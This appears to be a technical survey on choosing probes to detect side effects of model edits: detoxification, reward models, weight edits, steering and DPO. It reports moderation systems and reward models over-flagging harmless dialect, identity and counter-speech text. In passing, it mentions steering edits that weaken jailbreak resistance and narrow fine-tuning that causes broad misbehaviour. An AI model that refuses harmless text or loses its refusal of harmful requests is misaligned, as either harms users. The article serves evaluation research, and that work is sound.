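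The AAE tweets in these sets may really have been more offensive, so the correlations don't prove that the labels were wrong. The smaller set began with a search for terms from a hate speech database. To separate the effect of the tweets from that of the labelers, Sap and colleagues had new workers label 1,351 of the tweets under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, workers said that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. That fell to 33.1% when they saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. This shows that the labels depend on what labelers know about the dialect. It doesn't show which answers are correct, since some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

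Labelers' own views also affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 people rated 15 posts, and the more conservative raters tended to rate African American English (AAE) as more toxic.

These are examples of annotation bias, in which labelers misjudge the text. A classifier can also go wrong when every label is correct, if the sample is unbalanced. This is called sampling bias. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) found it in a set of 127,820 comments by Wikipedia editors. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set was similar, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). A classifier that treats the word as a sign of toxicity will be right more often than not on such data,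 but it will also give "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the identity words, and retraining the classifier. They measured how often a toxic comment scored higher than a nontoxic one. On 77,000 artificial sentences with identity words, this rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. When they added 4,620 random passages instead, it fell to 94.6%, so the improvement depended on which passages were added. On ordinary comments, the balanced classifier scored 95.9% and the original 96.0%, so testing only on those comments would have revealed neither the problem nor the improvement.

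Sampling bias could also affect how a classifier treats dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that even with perfect labels, a classifier may learn a false link between African American English and abuse.

### Whether current signals still make these errors

Many still do. The evidence is stronger for moderation classifiers than for reward models, which score replies so that preference training can make high-scoring ones more likely.

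Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used software to rewrite the prompts and replies in AAE, following rules that AAE speakers had checked. All 17 models became less accurate at picking the better reply, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt, a request for help interpreting blood test results, was the same in both versions. One reward model scored the reply that recommended seeing a doctor higher when the replies had their original wording, but after the rewrite it scored the reply that enthusiastically agreed to review the results higher.

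All 17 models also gave the AAE version of a reply a lower score than the original. But when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine models scored the AAE version higher, six scored the mainstream one higher and two showed no clear difference. Much of the penalty in the first test may therefore come from awkward rewriting. In an earlier check of some of the rewriting rules, AAE-speaking students rated the naturalness of the results at only 3 out of 5. The second test is also limited because it consisted mostly of social media posts, which the reward models scored without a prompt. It is still unclear whether reward models penalize AAE as people actually write it.

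Typos can help show whether a filter is reacting to dialect or to unfamiliar text in general. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on prompts in five English dialects. One filter, PromptGuard, blocked 43.6% of harmless prompts in AAE, 23.4 percentage points more than in standard English. The researchers also tried typos that changed the text by a similar amount, and concluded that the filters were reacting to dialect. But Indian English had almost no penalty, and another safety method, SLD, blocked fewer than 1% of harmless AAE prompts.

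In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. In one experiment on identity words, they replaced the minority group named in a sentence with the corresponding majority group. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher for hate, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the same sentences about the majority group. Words for Asian and Latino people made little difference, and the Latino words often lowered the score.

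Newer moderation models have similar problems. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested three open models on 973 harmless English statements that resemble hate speech, such as identity mentions and replies to abuse. The models flagged 26%, 41% and 61% of them. The two models with the lowest rates come from the same family, and the larger one made fewer errors, so scale seems to help. These figures may overstate the problem in normal use, because the models are meant to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech. All three researchers also have a commercial interest, having founded or advised a company that develops moderation systems.

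Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post as reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with these labels ranged from slightly worse than chance to weak. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory use, so on these posts it was in effect detecting the slur itself.

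Safety training might correct how a model treats identity words without correcting how it treats dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models were fairly positive about African Americans when a prompt named their race but judged them negatively when only dialect implied it. An evaluator therefore needs separate probes for identity words and dialect, because a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

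### How edit strength amplifies a small error

Guided decoding shows how a modest error in the signal becomes a large change in the output. In the basic formula from Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, the new probability of a token is proportional to

*P*(token) × *P*(nontoxic | text so far and token)^*w*

The first factor is the unedited model's probability, the second is the classifier's, and *w* is the edit strength (GeDi's ω). Suppose two continuations are equally acceptable and equally likely before the edit, but the classifier gives one a 0.95 probability of being nontoxic and the other only 0.50, perhaps because it is in AAE. At *w* = 1, the edit makes the second continuation 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 times less likely relative to the first. At *w* = 5, it makes it 1.9⁵, or about 25, times less likely. If these were the only two options, the model would produce the second 34%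 of the time at *w* = 1 and 4% of the time at *w* = 5.

| Edit strength *w* | Penalty when scores are 0.95 and 0.50 | Penalty when scores are 0.95 and 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 230 million | 170 |

The first row uses the strength from Xu and colleagues' main comparison, and the last row uses GeDi's default. The table simplifies GeDi, which also adjusts its scores for text length and removes some low-scoring tokens.

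The right-hand column matters for choosing probes because a strong edit makes a text much less likely even when the classifier gives it a 0.80 chance of being nontoxic. The classifier doesn't flag such a text, so a list of wrongly flagged texts would omit it. For guided decoding, evaluators should therefore compare the scores themselves and not just count the texts that cross a threshold.

Real gaps can be much larger. Sap and colleagues give the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which in AAE means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective scored the first as 95% toxic and the second as 6%. If a guided decoder used these scores, the relative penalty would be 0.94/0.05, or about 19, even at *w* = 1.

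Preference training's standard objective maximizes the reward minus a constant β times a KL penalty. The ideal solution has a similar formula, which multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(reward/β), so lowering β has the same effect as raising *w*. If a harmless reply in AAE scores one point lower than its equivalent, it becomes 2.7 times less likely relative to that equivalent at β = 1 and about 22,000 times less likely at β = 0.1. Actual training usually stops well short of this ideal.

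A filter works differently because all that matters is whether a document scores above its threshold. The strictest data filter in the previous section removed every document that scored above 0.05, so it treated a harmless document scoring 0.10 the same as one scoring 0.90. An evaluator who looked for errors at the usual moderation threshold of 0.7 or higher would have missed most of what that filter removed.

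### Turning the signal's errors into probes

The procedure has five steps, and an evaluator can complete all of them before the edit exists.

1. Collect varied text that people judge acceptable, including text from the communities that the edit might affect. The judges should not see the signal's scores.
2. Score every text with the edit signal, using the version and settings that the edit will use.
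3. Read the harmless texts with the worst scores and group them by what they have in common.
4. Ask people who know the dialect or group whether these texts are natural and really acceptable.
5. For each group that remains, add matched texts that the signal scores correctly.

Using a toxicity classifier to choose the acceptable text in step 1 removes the errors the evaluator is looking for, because it excludes harmless text that the classifier mislabels as toxic. Xu and colleagues used Perspective to select their nontoxic tweets, so their test probably left out many of the harmless AAE tweets that were most at risk, and the true damage may have been greater than they measured.

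Hartmann and colleagues provide a worked example of step 3. They randomly sampled 928 texts that the services had flagged but that were labeled harmless in the datasets. For each text, they estimated how much each word had contributed to the score and assigned a category such as counter-speech, dialect or reclaimed words. Neutral sentences in which only the identity word had raised the score made up 27% of Microsoft's errors but 6% of Perspective's. Because errors can differ this much between services, step 2 uses the edit's own signal rather than a similar one.

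Their results also show why step 4 is necessary. Depending on the service, the researchers decided that 2% to 13% of the supposed errors were hateful after all, and they were unsure about another 9% to 17%. Without step 4, the probe would include some text that the edit should suppress.

To judge a category's importance, the evaluator should measure the fraction of its acceptable texts that the signal penalizes, rather than its share of the errors. Dialect accounted for only 1% to 7% of the errors in this sample, but possibly because the datasets contained little dialect. Once a category is chosen for the final probe, the evaluator should use fresh texts from it, whatever their scores, because a probe made only of the worst-scoring texts would exaggerate the harm to the category as a whole.

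Comparing the matched texts in step 5 shows whether the edit harms one half of a probe more than the other. If the loss rises equally on both halves, the harm is general and the signal's error is probably not the cause. A later section explains how to write good pairs.

### Candidate groups for a toxicity edit

The table gives one example for each of six groups. The first pair comes from Sap and colleagues. "I am a gay man" comes from Dixon and colleagues, and the "queer rights" sentence comes from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. The other examples are invented.

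| Group | Acceptable text | Matched text |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | I saw his ass yesterday. | I saw him yesterday. |
| Identity mentions | I am a gay man. | I am a tall man. |
| Reclaimed words | We fought hard for queer rights. | We fought hard for voting rights. |
| Quoted abuse | He called me a filthy immigrant, and my boss just laughed. | He called me a terrible driver, and my boss just laughed. |
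| Counter-speech | Anyone who says Muslims don't belong here is wrong. | Anyone who says cyclists don't belong here is wrong. |
| Sexual health | How often should I check my breasts for lumps? | How often should I check my skin for moles? |

AAE and identity mentions have the strongest case for inclusion, because researchers have found both the errors in the signal and the damage in detoxified models. An identity probe should test many groups separately, because an average over all identity words would hide differences between them. In the commercial services, the effect of "gay" was several times larger than that of LGBTQ+ words in general.

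There is strong evidence of errors on reclaimed words, but people disagree about whether a model should produce these words, so the probe should test whether the model understands them rather than whether it produces them. A probe containing only one slur could mislead, because the systems that Chance and Chang tested did best on a slur against women and worst on the n-word.

Quoted abuse and counter-speech overlap because people often repeat a hateful claim to reject it. The smallest model tested by Sabadin and colleagues flagged about 65% of counter-speech, compared with 41% of all harmless English statements. Quoted abuse still needs its own probe because many people who quote abuse are reporting it. If an edit makes a model avoid the subject, the model will fail users who ask for help with harassment.

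There is little evidence on sexual health. Hartmann and colleagues list "breast" among the words that contributed most to wrongly flagged texts for Microsoft's service, and "penis" among those for Amazon's. Neither result comes from a test of health questions, and a classifier might handle a full medical question better than an insult containing the same word. Still, scoring a few hundred sexual health questions would take little work, and the evaluator could drop them from the probes if the signal handled them well.

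### When the signal is a set of preference pairs

Preference pairs don't score text by themselves, but if the developer has trained a reward model on them, the evaluator can use it in step 2. One useful test compares the rewards for matched texts, such as a reply in AAE and its equivalent in mainstream English. Another, which Mire and colleagues used for their accuracy result, rewrites both replies in a pair in AAE and checks whether the reward model still prefers the better one. The second test is often more informative because a model can consistently score AAE lower and still rank replies in AAE correctly.

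Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train on the pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model then defines an implicit reward, which Mire and colleagues compute from the log of the reply's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original. This log ratio is also the amount by which training lowered the total loss on the reply. Scoring a text with the implicit reward is therefore the same calculation as measuring how much the edit damaged the model's predictions of that text, and the evaluator can do it only after the edit.

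Before the edit, the evaluator can count how often each kind of text appears among the preferred and rejected replies. If identity words are much more common among rejected replies, the pairs have the same imbalance that Dixon and colleagues found in Wikipedia comments. The evaluator should also look for kinds of text that hardly appear in either group. Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the preference data behind their reward models and suggest that this partly explains the models' lower accuracy on it.

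### When the signal is a written rubric

Some edits use a language model to judge text by written rules. Evaluators can find probes by reading the rules, especially where the rules are vague or don't cover a case, but the judge may not follow them. The moderation model LlamaGuard 3 defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people because of personal characteristics. Chance and Chang argue that reclaimed slurs fall outside this definition, yet the model often flagged them, and it put reclaimed and derogatory uses in largely the same categories. So evaluators have to score texts with the actual judge and the full prompt the edit will use.

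One possible remedy is to add a sentence to the rubric saying that reclaimed words are allowed. When Chance and Chang did this with ShieldGemma, a model from Google, the average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the new rule mostly made the judge more lenient rather than better at telling the two apart, although the larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests some improvement. Definitions helped three other systems and made two worse. When the signal is a rubric, each probe should therefore include harmful text alongside the harmless text, and the evaluator should repeat step 2 whenever the wording changes.

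A judge's explanations are weak evidence of why it made a mistake. After Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt, the models repeated words from those definitions whether they were explaining why a use was derogatory or why it wasn't. For example, "reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a use was derogatory.

### Where the procedure fails

The signal may be unavailable because a company keeps its reward model private or a service closes. Much of the detoxification research relied on Perspective API, which will close after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Developers who used it can score a large pool of text before then and save the results. After that, they'll need a substitute, and substitutes can differ greatly. On one dataset, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective flagged 1.2% of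 harmless texts, while Google's other moderation service flagged 39.1%. A substitute's errors can suggest groups to test, but finding no errors in the substitute is little evidence that the original signal had none.

The pool may also lack the affected text. Hartmann and colleagues wanted to test words for disability, but the artificial sentences they took from Dixon and colleagues contained none, and their other source had too few for a reliable estimate. A random sample of web text would have the same problem with AAE, since by the earlier estimates only about seven in 10,000 documents would be in the dialect. Evaluators need to seek out such text, so they must already suspect that it is at risk.

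The damage may not come from the signal's errors. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective was, if anything, lenient toward words for Latino people. Yet Welbl and colleagues' data filter, which used an earlier version of Perspective, harmed text about Hispanic Americans more than text about any other ethnic group. The studies used different texts and were three years apart, so they don't directly conflict, but an evaluator who relied on the swapped-word test would have given that group low priority. The filter also lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of last-word prediction, which an evaluator would probably not have thought of using after reading the harmless documents the filter removed.

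## Deriving probes from the change inside the model

An edit can damage text that its signal scored correctly, because a model often uses the same internal parts for unrelated kinds of text. Studying the signal's errors won't reveal this damage, but studying the edit itself can. Most edits change weights or activations by a known rule, which an evaluator can use to predict which inputs the edit will disturb most. The evaluator can then rank a large pool of text by expected disturbance and draw probes from the ranking. Filters are the exception, because filtering either leaves the model's weights unchanged or requires training a new model from scratch.

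### Rank-one weight edits

A layer's weight matrix **W** turns each vector that reaches it, called a key, into an output. Suppose a developer wants the model to believe that the Louvre is in Rome. Let **k** be the key that arrives when the model reads "Louvre", and **r** the change in output that would produce the new answer. The smallest change to the matrix that has this effect is

Δ = **r** **k**ᵀ / (**k** · **k**)

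Every other input passes through the same matrix. If its key is **k′**, its output changes by

Δ**k′** = **r** × (**k** · **k′**) / (**k** · **k**)

When both keys have length one, the fraction is their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. An input whose key has a cosine of 0.8 with the edited key receives 80% of the update. A negative cosine pushes the output in the opposite direction.

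Practical methods also try to protect other knowledge. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, give a general formula for such methods, which penalizes changes to a sample of other keys. For a single edit, the share of the update that reaches another input becomes

(**k**ᵀ**C**⁻¹**k′**) / (**k**ᵀ**C**⁻¹**k**)

where **C** is the sum of **kk**ᵀ over the sampled keys. The effect is to discount overlap in directions that are common in ordinary text. Suppose keys have two components, and the first contributes 100 times as much to **C** as the second. The keys (0.90, 0.44) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.90, but the second input receives less than 5% of the update. An evaluator who ranked texts by plain cosine would put it near the top by mistake.

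Each token in a text has its own key, so a text's score should be the highest overlap among its tokens. If the edit spans several layers, the evaluator needs to calculate the overlap in each one.

Changing a single neuron's output vector disturbs each input in proportion to the neuron's activation on it, because the neuron adds its activation times that vector to the model's running computation. Some neurons are much safer to edit than others. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) studied a model trained so that many of its neurons act like switches. Edits of equal strength produced a median KL divergence on unrelated text of 0.000045 for neurons that were almost always fully on or off, and 0.017 for the least switch-like neurons. However, most of the worst neurons were in the earliest layers, so depth may explain part of the difference.

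### Removing a direction or adding a vector

Some edits remove a direction from the model's activations. If **d** is a vector of length one along that direction, the edit replaces the activation **h** with

**h′** = **h** − (**h** · **d**)**d**

The size of the change is |**h** · **d**|, the size of the input's projection on the direction. The change is twelve times as large for a text with a projection of 6 as for one with a projection of 0.5, and it is zero for a text with no projection.

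We can use this to check the worry about Duan and colleagues' edit, which removed directions whose closest words included "males" and "Females". Ranking ordinary sentences by their projection onto those directions would show whether harmless text about men and women is near the top. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar direction in GPT-2 medium. The words it promoted most included "breasts", "girlfriends" and "vagina", so questions about sexual health would be a sensible probe for any edit that removed it.

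Steering usually adds a vector instead. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form, **h′** = **h** + α**d**, where **d** is now the steering vector and α the edit strength. Every input shifts by the same amount, so inputs can't be ranked by the size of the shift, but they do differ in how close each already was to a different outcome.

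*MetaSteer* (2026) notes that the difference between two next tokens' log-probabilities is the dot product of the model's final activation with a fixed vector for that pair. Adding α**d** to the final activation therefore changes this difference by the same amount for every input. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the change reduces the more likely token's lead by one nat. If its lead was 0.5 nats, its probability falls from 62% to 38% and the model's choice flips. If its lead was 6 nats, its probability falls only from 99.8% to 99.3%.

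The edit is therefore most likely to change behavior on inputs where the unedited model is about as likely to show the behavior as not. For refusal, for example, an evaluator can find these inputs by sampling several answers to each prompt and keeping the prompts that the unedited model refuses about half the time. This argument is only approximate when the edit adds the vector at an earlier layer, because later layers can respond to the same shift differently on different inputs.

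### Fine-tuning

A gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. In the simplest form of training, which *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) uses to analyze DPO, each step changes the weights by minus the learning rate η times the gradient of the edit's loss. For a small step, the loss on a probe then changes by approximately

−η × (**g**ₚᵣₒᵦₑ · **g**ₑdᵢₜ)

where the two **g**s are the gradients of the probe's loss and the edit's loss. If the dot product is positive, training on the edit also lowers the probe's loss. If it is negative, the probe's loss rises. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a dot product of −50, one step raises the loss by about 0.05 nats.

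The texts to worry about are therefore those with the most negative dot products, not those most similar to the edit's training data. For LoRA, only the gradients of the added matrix matter.

The formula covers one step, but a real edit may take thousands, and the gradients change along the way. An evaluator can recompute the gradients at several checkpoints and add up the predictions. Common optimizers also rescale the step for each weight, which the formula does not account for.

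### Turning scores into probes

| Edit | Texts to put at the top | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-one weight edit | Highest overlap with the edited key | Activations at the edited layer, and a sample of ordinary keys |
| Single-neuron edit | Strongest activation of the neuron | Activations |
| Removed direction | Largest projection, positive or negative | Activations and the direction |
| Added vector | Smallest gap between the two likeliest outcomes | Token probabilities or repeated samples |
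| Fine-tuning | Most negative dot product of gradients | Weights, and the edit's training data and loss |

After ranking the pool, the evaluator draws an equal number of texts at random from the top, middle and bottom. Damage should be worst at the top. The middle and bottom samples test the ranking. If damage is as bad there as at the top, either it is general or the formula misses the main way it spreads. For fine-tuning, the middle consists of texts with dot products near zero, and the bottom consists of texts on which training should improve the model's performance.

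The texts at the top may also differ from the rest in length or difficulty. Matching texts across the three bands by their loss under the unedited model partly corrects for this.

Scores can also predict whether an edit will damage some kinds of text more than others. If the AAE halves of matched pairs have larger projections on a removed direction than the WAE halves, the edit should disturb AAE more. An evaluator can calculate these projections once the developer has chosen the direction, before any editing.

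Once the edited model exists, ranking the texts is not always worthwhile. Running both models once on every text in the pool and comparing their losses takes less computation than calculating gradients, and it measures the actual change rather than predicting it. Rankings are most useful before the edit, or when each test item needs a long generated answer or a human rater.

### CounterFact+

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) showed how much adapting a test to the edit can improve it. The paper builds on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements for testing factual edits. One edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. CounterFact then checks facts about similar subjects, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is", and counts how often the model gives the original answer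 a higher probability than the new one.

CounterFact+, a version of CounterFact, states the edit before each question: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows the share of questions that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, answered correctly. MEMIT extends ROME by spreading the change over several layers.

| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
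|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The added sentence also lowered the unedited model's score, so the raw drop from 79% to 33% overstates ROME's damage. The ROME-edited model scored 4 points lower than the unedited model on CounterFact and 30 points lower on CounterFact+. For MEMIT, the difference grew from 1 point to 23. MEMIT looked safest on CounterFact, but fine-tuning looked safest on CounterFact+.

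The key formula offers a likely explanation. Montesquieu's key may overlap little with Darrieux's, so a question about Montesquieu alone triggers only a small part of the update. Once the prompt names Darrieux, the model writes nearly the full update into its activations at her name, and later tokens can use it. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues didn't measure keys, so their experiment doesn't confirm this. They came up with the test by inspecting failures by hand.

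The same method should work for other edits tied to a name or term. Thaker and colleagues similarly inserted "SARS-CoV-2" into harmless exam questions. Both tests require knowing what the edit targeted, but not access to the model's internals.

### Does similarity predict the damage?

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether gradients predict how an edit affects related facts. They computed the cosine similarity between the gradients for an edited fact and a related fact, then compared it with how the related fact changed after ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. The correlation reached 0.85.

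That result concerns intended changes. For example, if an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the model should also infer that he speaks Arabic. The benchmark also had two sets of facts that should have stayed the same, which are the ones relevant to side effects. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation on those sets. They took this as a sign that the measure works specifically where knowledge should change, but it is a negative result for an evaluator looking for side effects.

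Gradient similarity helped explain one kind of error. After the DiCaprio edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a fact and its negation were very similar, so an edit to one carried over to the other. Negated versions of the edited statement are therefore easy and worthwhile probes.

The best evidence for ranking by similarity comes from activations. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between pairs of facts, using the activation at the end of each fact's subject in the last of the layers thought to store facts. They then edited one fact in each of 1,000 pairs and measured how much the model's output for the other changed. Across five weight-editing methods and three models, the rank correlation between activation similarity and the size of the change was 0.70 to 0.92,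 compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity.

Outputs barely changed below a cosine of about 0.7, but the changes grew quickly above it. Many similar pairs had different subjects. One cluster in GPT-J contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, so testing only with further questions about the edited subject would miss most of the cluster.

These correlations probably overstate how well the ranking would work on an ordinary pool. Baser and colleagues selected their pairs to cover a wide range of measured changes after one of the edits. In their full corpus, most pairs had cosines between 0.2 and 0.6, where the changes are small, so a random sample would contain less variation to predict. The paper's figures for Llama 3 are also inconsistent. One table gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with the shift in outputs, while another gives 0.62 to 0.71 for what appears to be the same measurement.

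High similarity indicates a risk of damage, but damage doesn't always follow. When the team changed the capital of Denmark to London in GPT-2 XL, the log-probability of Stockholm as the capital of Sweden moved by only 0.07, despite a cosine similarity of 0.88. But the paper also describes some larger effects as "minimal". For example, changing Germany's official language to English moved the log-probability of Polish as Poland's language by 1.43, about a fourfold change in probability if the logarithms are natural.

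The comparison also doesn't show that gradients are a poor guide to fine-tuning, because the experiment didn't include fine-tuning. All five methods edit selected weight matrices directly, so the key formula applies to them. Gradients are the relevant quantity for fine-tuning.

*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train on one domain after another. Training on different domains mostly changed different neurons, but later training still damaged performance on earlier domains. The overlap between the neurons the model used when running on each domain was a better guide to the damage. Mathematics and question answering had the most overlap, at 0.515 on a scale from 0 to 1, and later training on question answering damaged mathematics more than any other later training did. With only four domains, this is weak evidence for a general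 rule, but it is a good reason not to assume that training is safe because it changes different weights.

Comparing weight changes can still suggest what to test. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* compared the changes from various fine-tuning runs with a weight change associated with "evil" behavior. With a few exceptions, similarity to that change identified the runs on data known to cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. The comparison required no examples of misbehavior. But a single similarity score doesn't show which behaviors have changed, so more probes are still needed.

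*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) attributes changes in how well steered models resist jailbreaks to overlap between the steering vectors and the directions involved in refusal. Even if that explanation is right, low overlap does not justify skipping refusal tests.

### Same-target controls

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) edits neurons to stop models from reciting passages from their training data. Each edit reduces how much a neuron promotes a particular token, such as the next word of a memorized sentence. The neuron is also active in other contexts, so the edit may make the model fail to predict that token where it is correct.

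The team tested this with same-target controls, which are other passages where the next token was one of the tokens suppressed by the edit and the unedited model predicted it correctly. On OLMo-7B, their main method made 19.3% of these predictions wrong, compared with 4.1% for REVS, an earlier method. A stronger setting of their method made 53.3% wrong. Yet under the main setting, accuracy on three standard benchmarks changed by less than 0.4 points.

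A sham edit, which has a similar size or procedure to the real one but lacks its target content, helps explain where the damage came from. The researchers applied the same rule to randomly chosen neurons in the same layers, making the same number of changes. Only 0.06% of the control predictions became wrong, so merely changing a few neurons wasn't enough to cause the damage. But the sham edits also left every memorized passage recoverable, so they matched the real edits in number of changes but not in effect.

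The comparison between methods depends on the model. On Llama 2 7B, REVS did more damage to the controls than the new method (12.4% versus 4.3%). In all four models that Hakimi and colleagues tested, the method that suppressed more passages also did more damage to the controls, though in one the difference was negligible. An evaluator should therefore compare the side effects of two edits only when they have similar success on their targets.

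These controls select passages by token but not by how active the edited neurons are, which is also part of the neuron formula. Ranking the passages by that activation as well should focus the test on those most at risk of side effects.

Damage can also build up across edits. After 50 cumulative edits, perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by an average of 1.3 from a starting value of 16.6. After 100, it had risen by an average of 52.9, with a range of 1.5 to 107.7 depending on the order of the edits. A model that passes the probes after each edit alone may therefore still be damaged by the edits combined.

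### What preference training changes in a detoxified model

Lee and colleagues examined how DPO detoxifies GPT-2 medium. They trained the model on pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations of Wikipedia prompts. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

The weights barely changed: each set, including the neurons that promote toxic words, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Those neurons were less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift of the activations away from the region where the neurons respond.

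Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. They tested GPT-2 medium and three newer models with two to eight billion parameters. In each unedited model, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. This produced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Ranking texts by how strongly they activate the toxic neurons, as the explanation above suggests, would therefore rely on only a small part of the effect.

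The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. About half of all neurons moved the activations away from the toxic direction and the others moved them toward it, but the overall shift was away. Yang and colleagues sorted the first set into four groups, by whether the neurons promote or oppose toxicity and whether they were positively or negatively active before training. Applying the shifts from all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two.

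A diffuse change in the weights can still have a simple effect on activations. *D-STEER* (Raina, 2025) reports that a single direction dominates DPO's change in the upper layers. *MetaSteer* likewise describes DPO as approximately adding a fixed vector, but warns that a fixed vector can't capture behavior that depends on context.

If the approximation holds, the texts most at risk are those where the unedited model gives nearly equal probability to a word the edit discourages and a harmless one. In an example from Lee and colleagues that fits this pattern, GPT-2's first choice to complete "You are such a piece of" was an obscenity and its second was "work". After DPO, "work" came first. That is an improvement when the model is writing freely, but an error when it is supposed to quote someone's abuse accurately. Sentences in which an AAE phrase and its WAE equivalent are about equally likely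 are also worth probing, because a small shift could make the model choose WAE almost every time.

Other kinds of preference training need different probes. Sepahvand and colleagues compared DPO with their own method, which makes toxic and nontoxic text indistinguishable inside the model. On an example prompt, DPO made small changes spread across tokens and layers, while their method concentrated its changes on the toxic tokens. A concentrated edit should be most likely to cause side effects on harmless text that contains such tokens, including quoted abuse and reclaimed words.

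None of the three detoxification studies that looked inside the models tested these predictions on dialect or identity mentions. The tiny weight changes they found could still have side effects, because they were enough to halve the toxicity score.

### Limits of the rankings

Each formula predicts the size of a change inside the model, not whether the change does harm. Later layers may cancel a large change or amplify a small one, and some changes are improvements. Baser and colleagues caution that they found correlations rather than causes, as do Qin and colleagues.

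The evidence is also narrow, since the strongest results concern short factual statements and direct weight edits in models of no more than eight billion parameters. These results support using activation overlap to choose probes for a factual edit. For detoxification, the rankings are a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but they shouldn't replace the AAE and identity probes that direct evidence already supports.

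Gradients take far more storage than activations, and less evidence supports using them. For an eight-billion-parameter model, Baser and colleagues needed about 32 gigabytes to store one fact's full gradient and 16 kilobytes to store its activation. A developer with the weights can rank thousands of texts by activation on a single large GPU.

An outside evaluator can often see only the model's answers. That rules out every ranking in the table except the one for added vectors, which can use repeated samples from the unedited model. The evaluator can still place the edited subject before unrelated questions, as in CounterFact+, or test whether the model can still produce a suppressed word where it belongs. The evaluator can also calculate the other rankings on a similar open model, but its keys and gradients may differ, so a low score there is weak evidence that a text is safe from side effects.

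## Testing the behaviors closest to the target

An evaluator who can see only a model's answers can still make a good guess about where an edit will do harm. The behaviors most at risk are often those closest to the target, because the model probably uses the same internal parts to produce them. For example, if a developer makes a chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests, it may also refuse fewer harmful ones.

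Goyal and Daumé divide specificity, the degree to which an edit changes only its target, into three levels:

- **General specificity:** the model stays fluent and performs as well as before on unrelated tasks.
- **Control specificity:** the model keeps its behavior on properties closely related to the target.
- **Robust specificity:** the model keeps those related behaviors when conditions change, for example when someone phrases a request adversarially.

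Control probes test related behaviors under ordinary conditions, and robustness probes test them under changed conditions. Earlier steering papers often checked whether an edit still worked on unfamiliar inputs. That check tests only the target behavior, so an edit can pass it and still damage a related behavior on the same inputs.

### The over-refusal experiment

Goyal and Daumé steered four chat models with two to eight billion parameters: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The goal was to make them answer more harmless requests that sound dangerous. The five steering methods differ mainly in how they find a direction in the model's activations:

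- Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on unwanted examples from the average on wanted ones.
- LinearProbe uses the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart.
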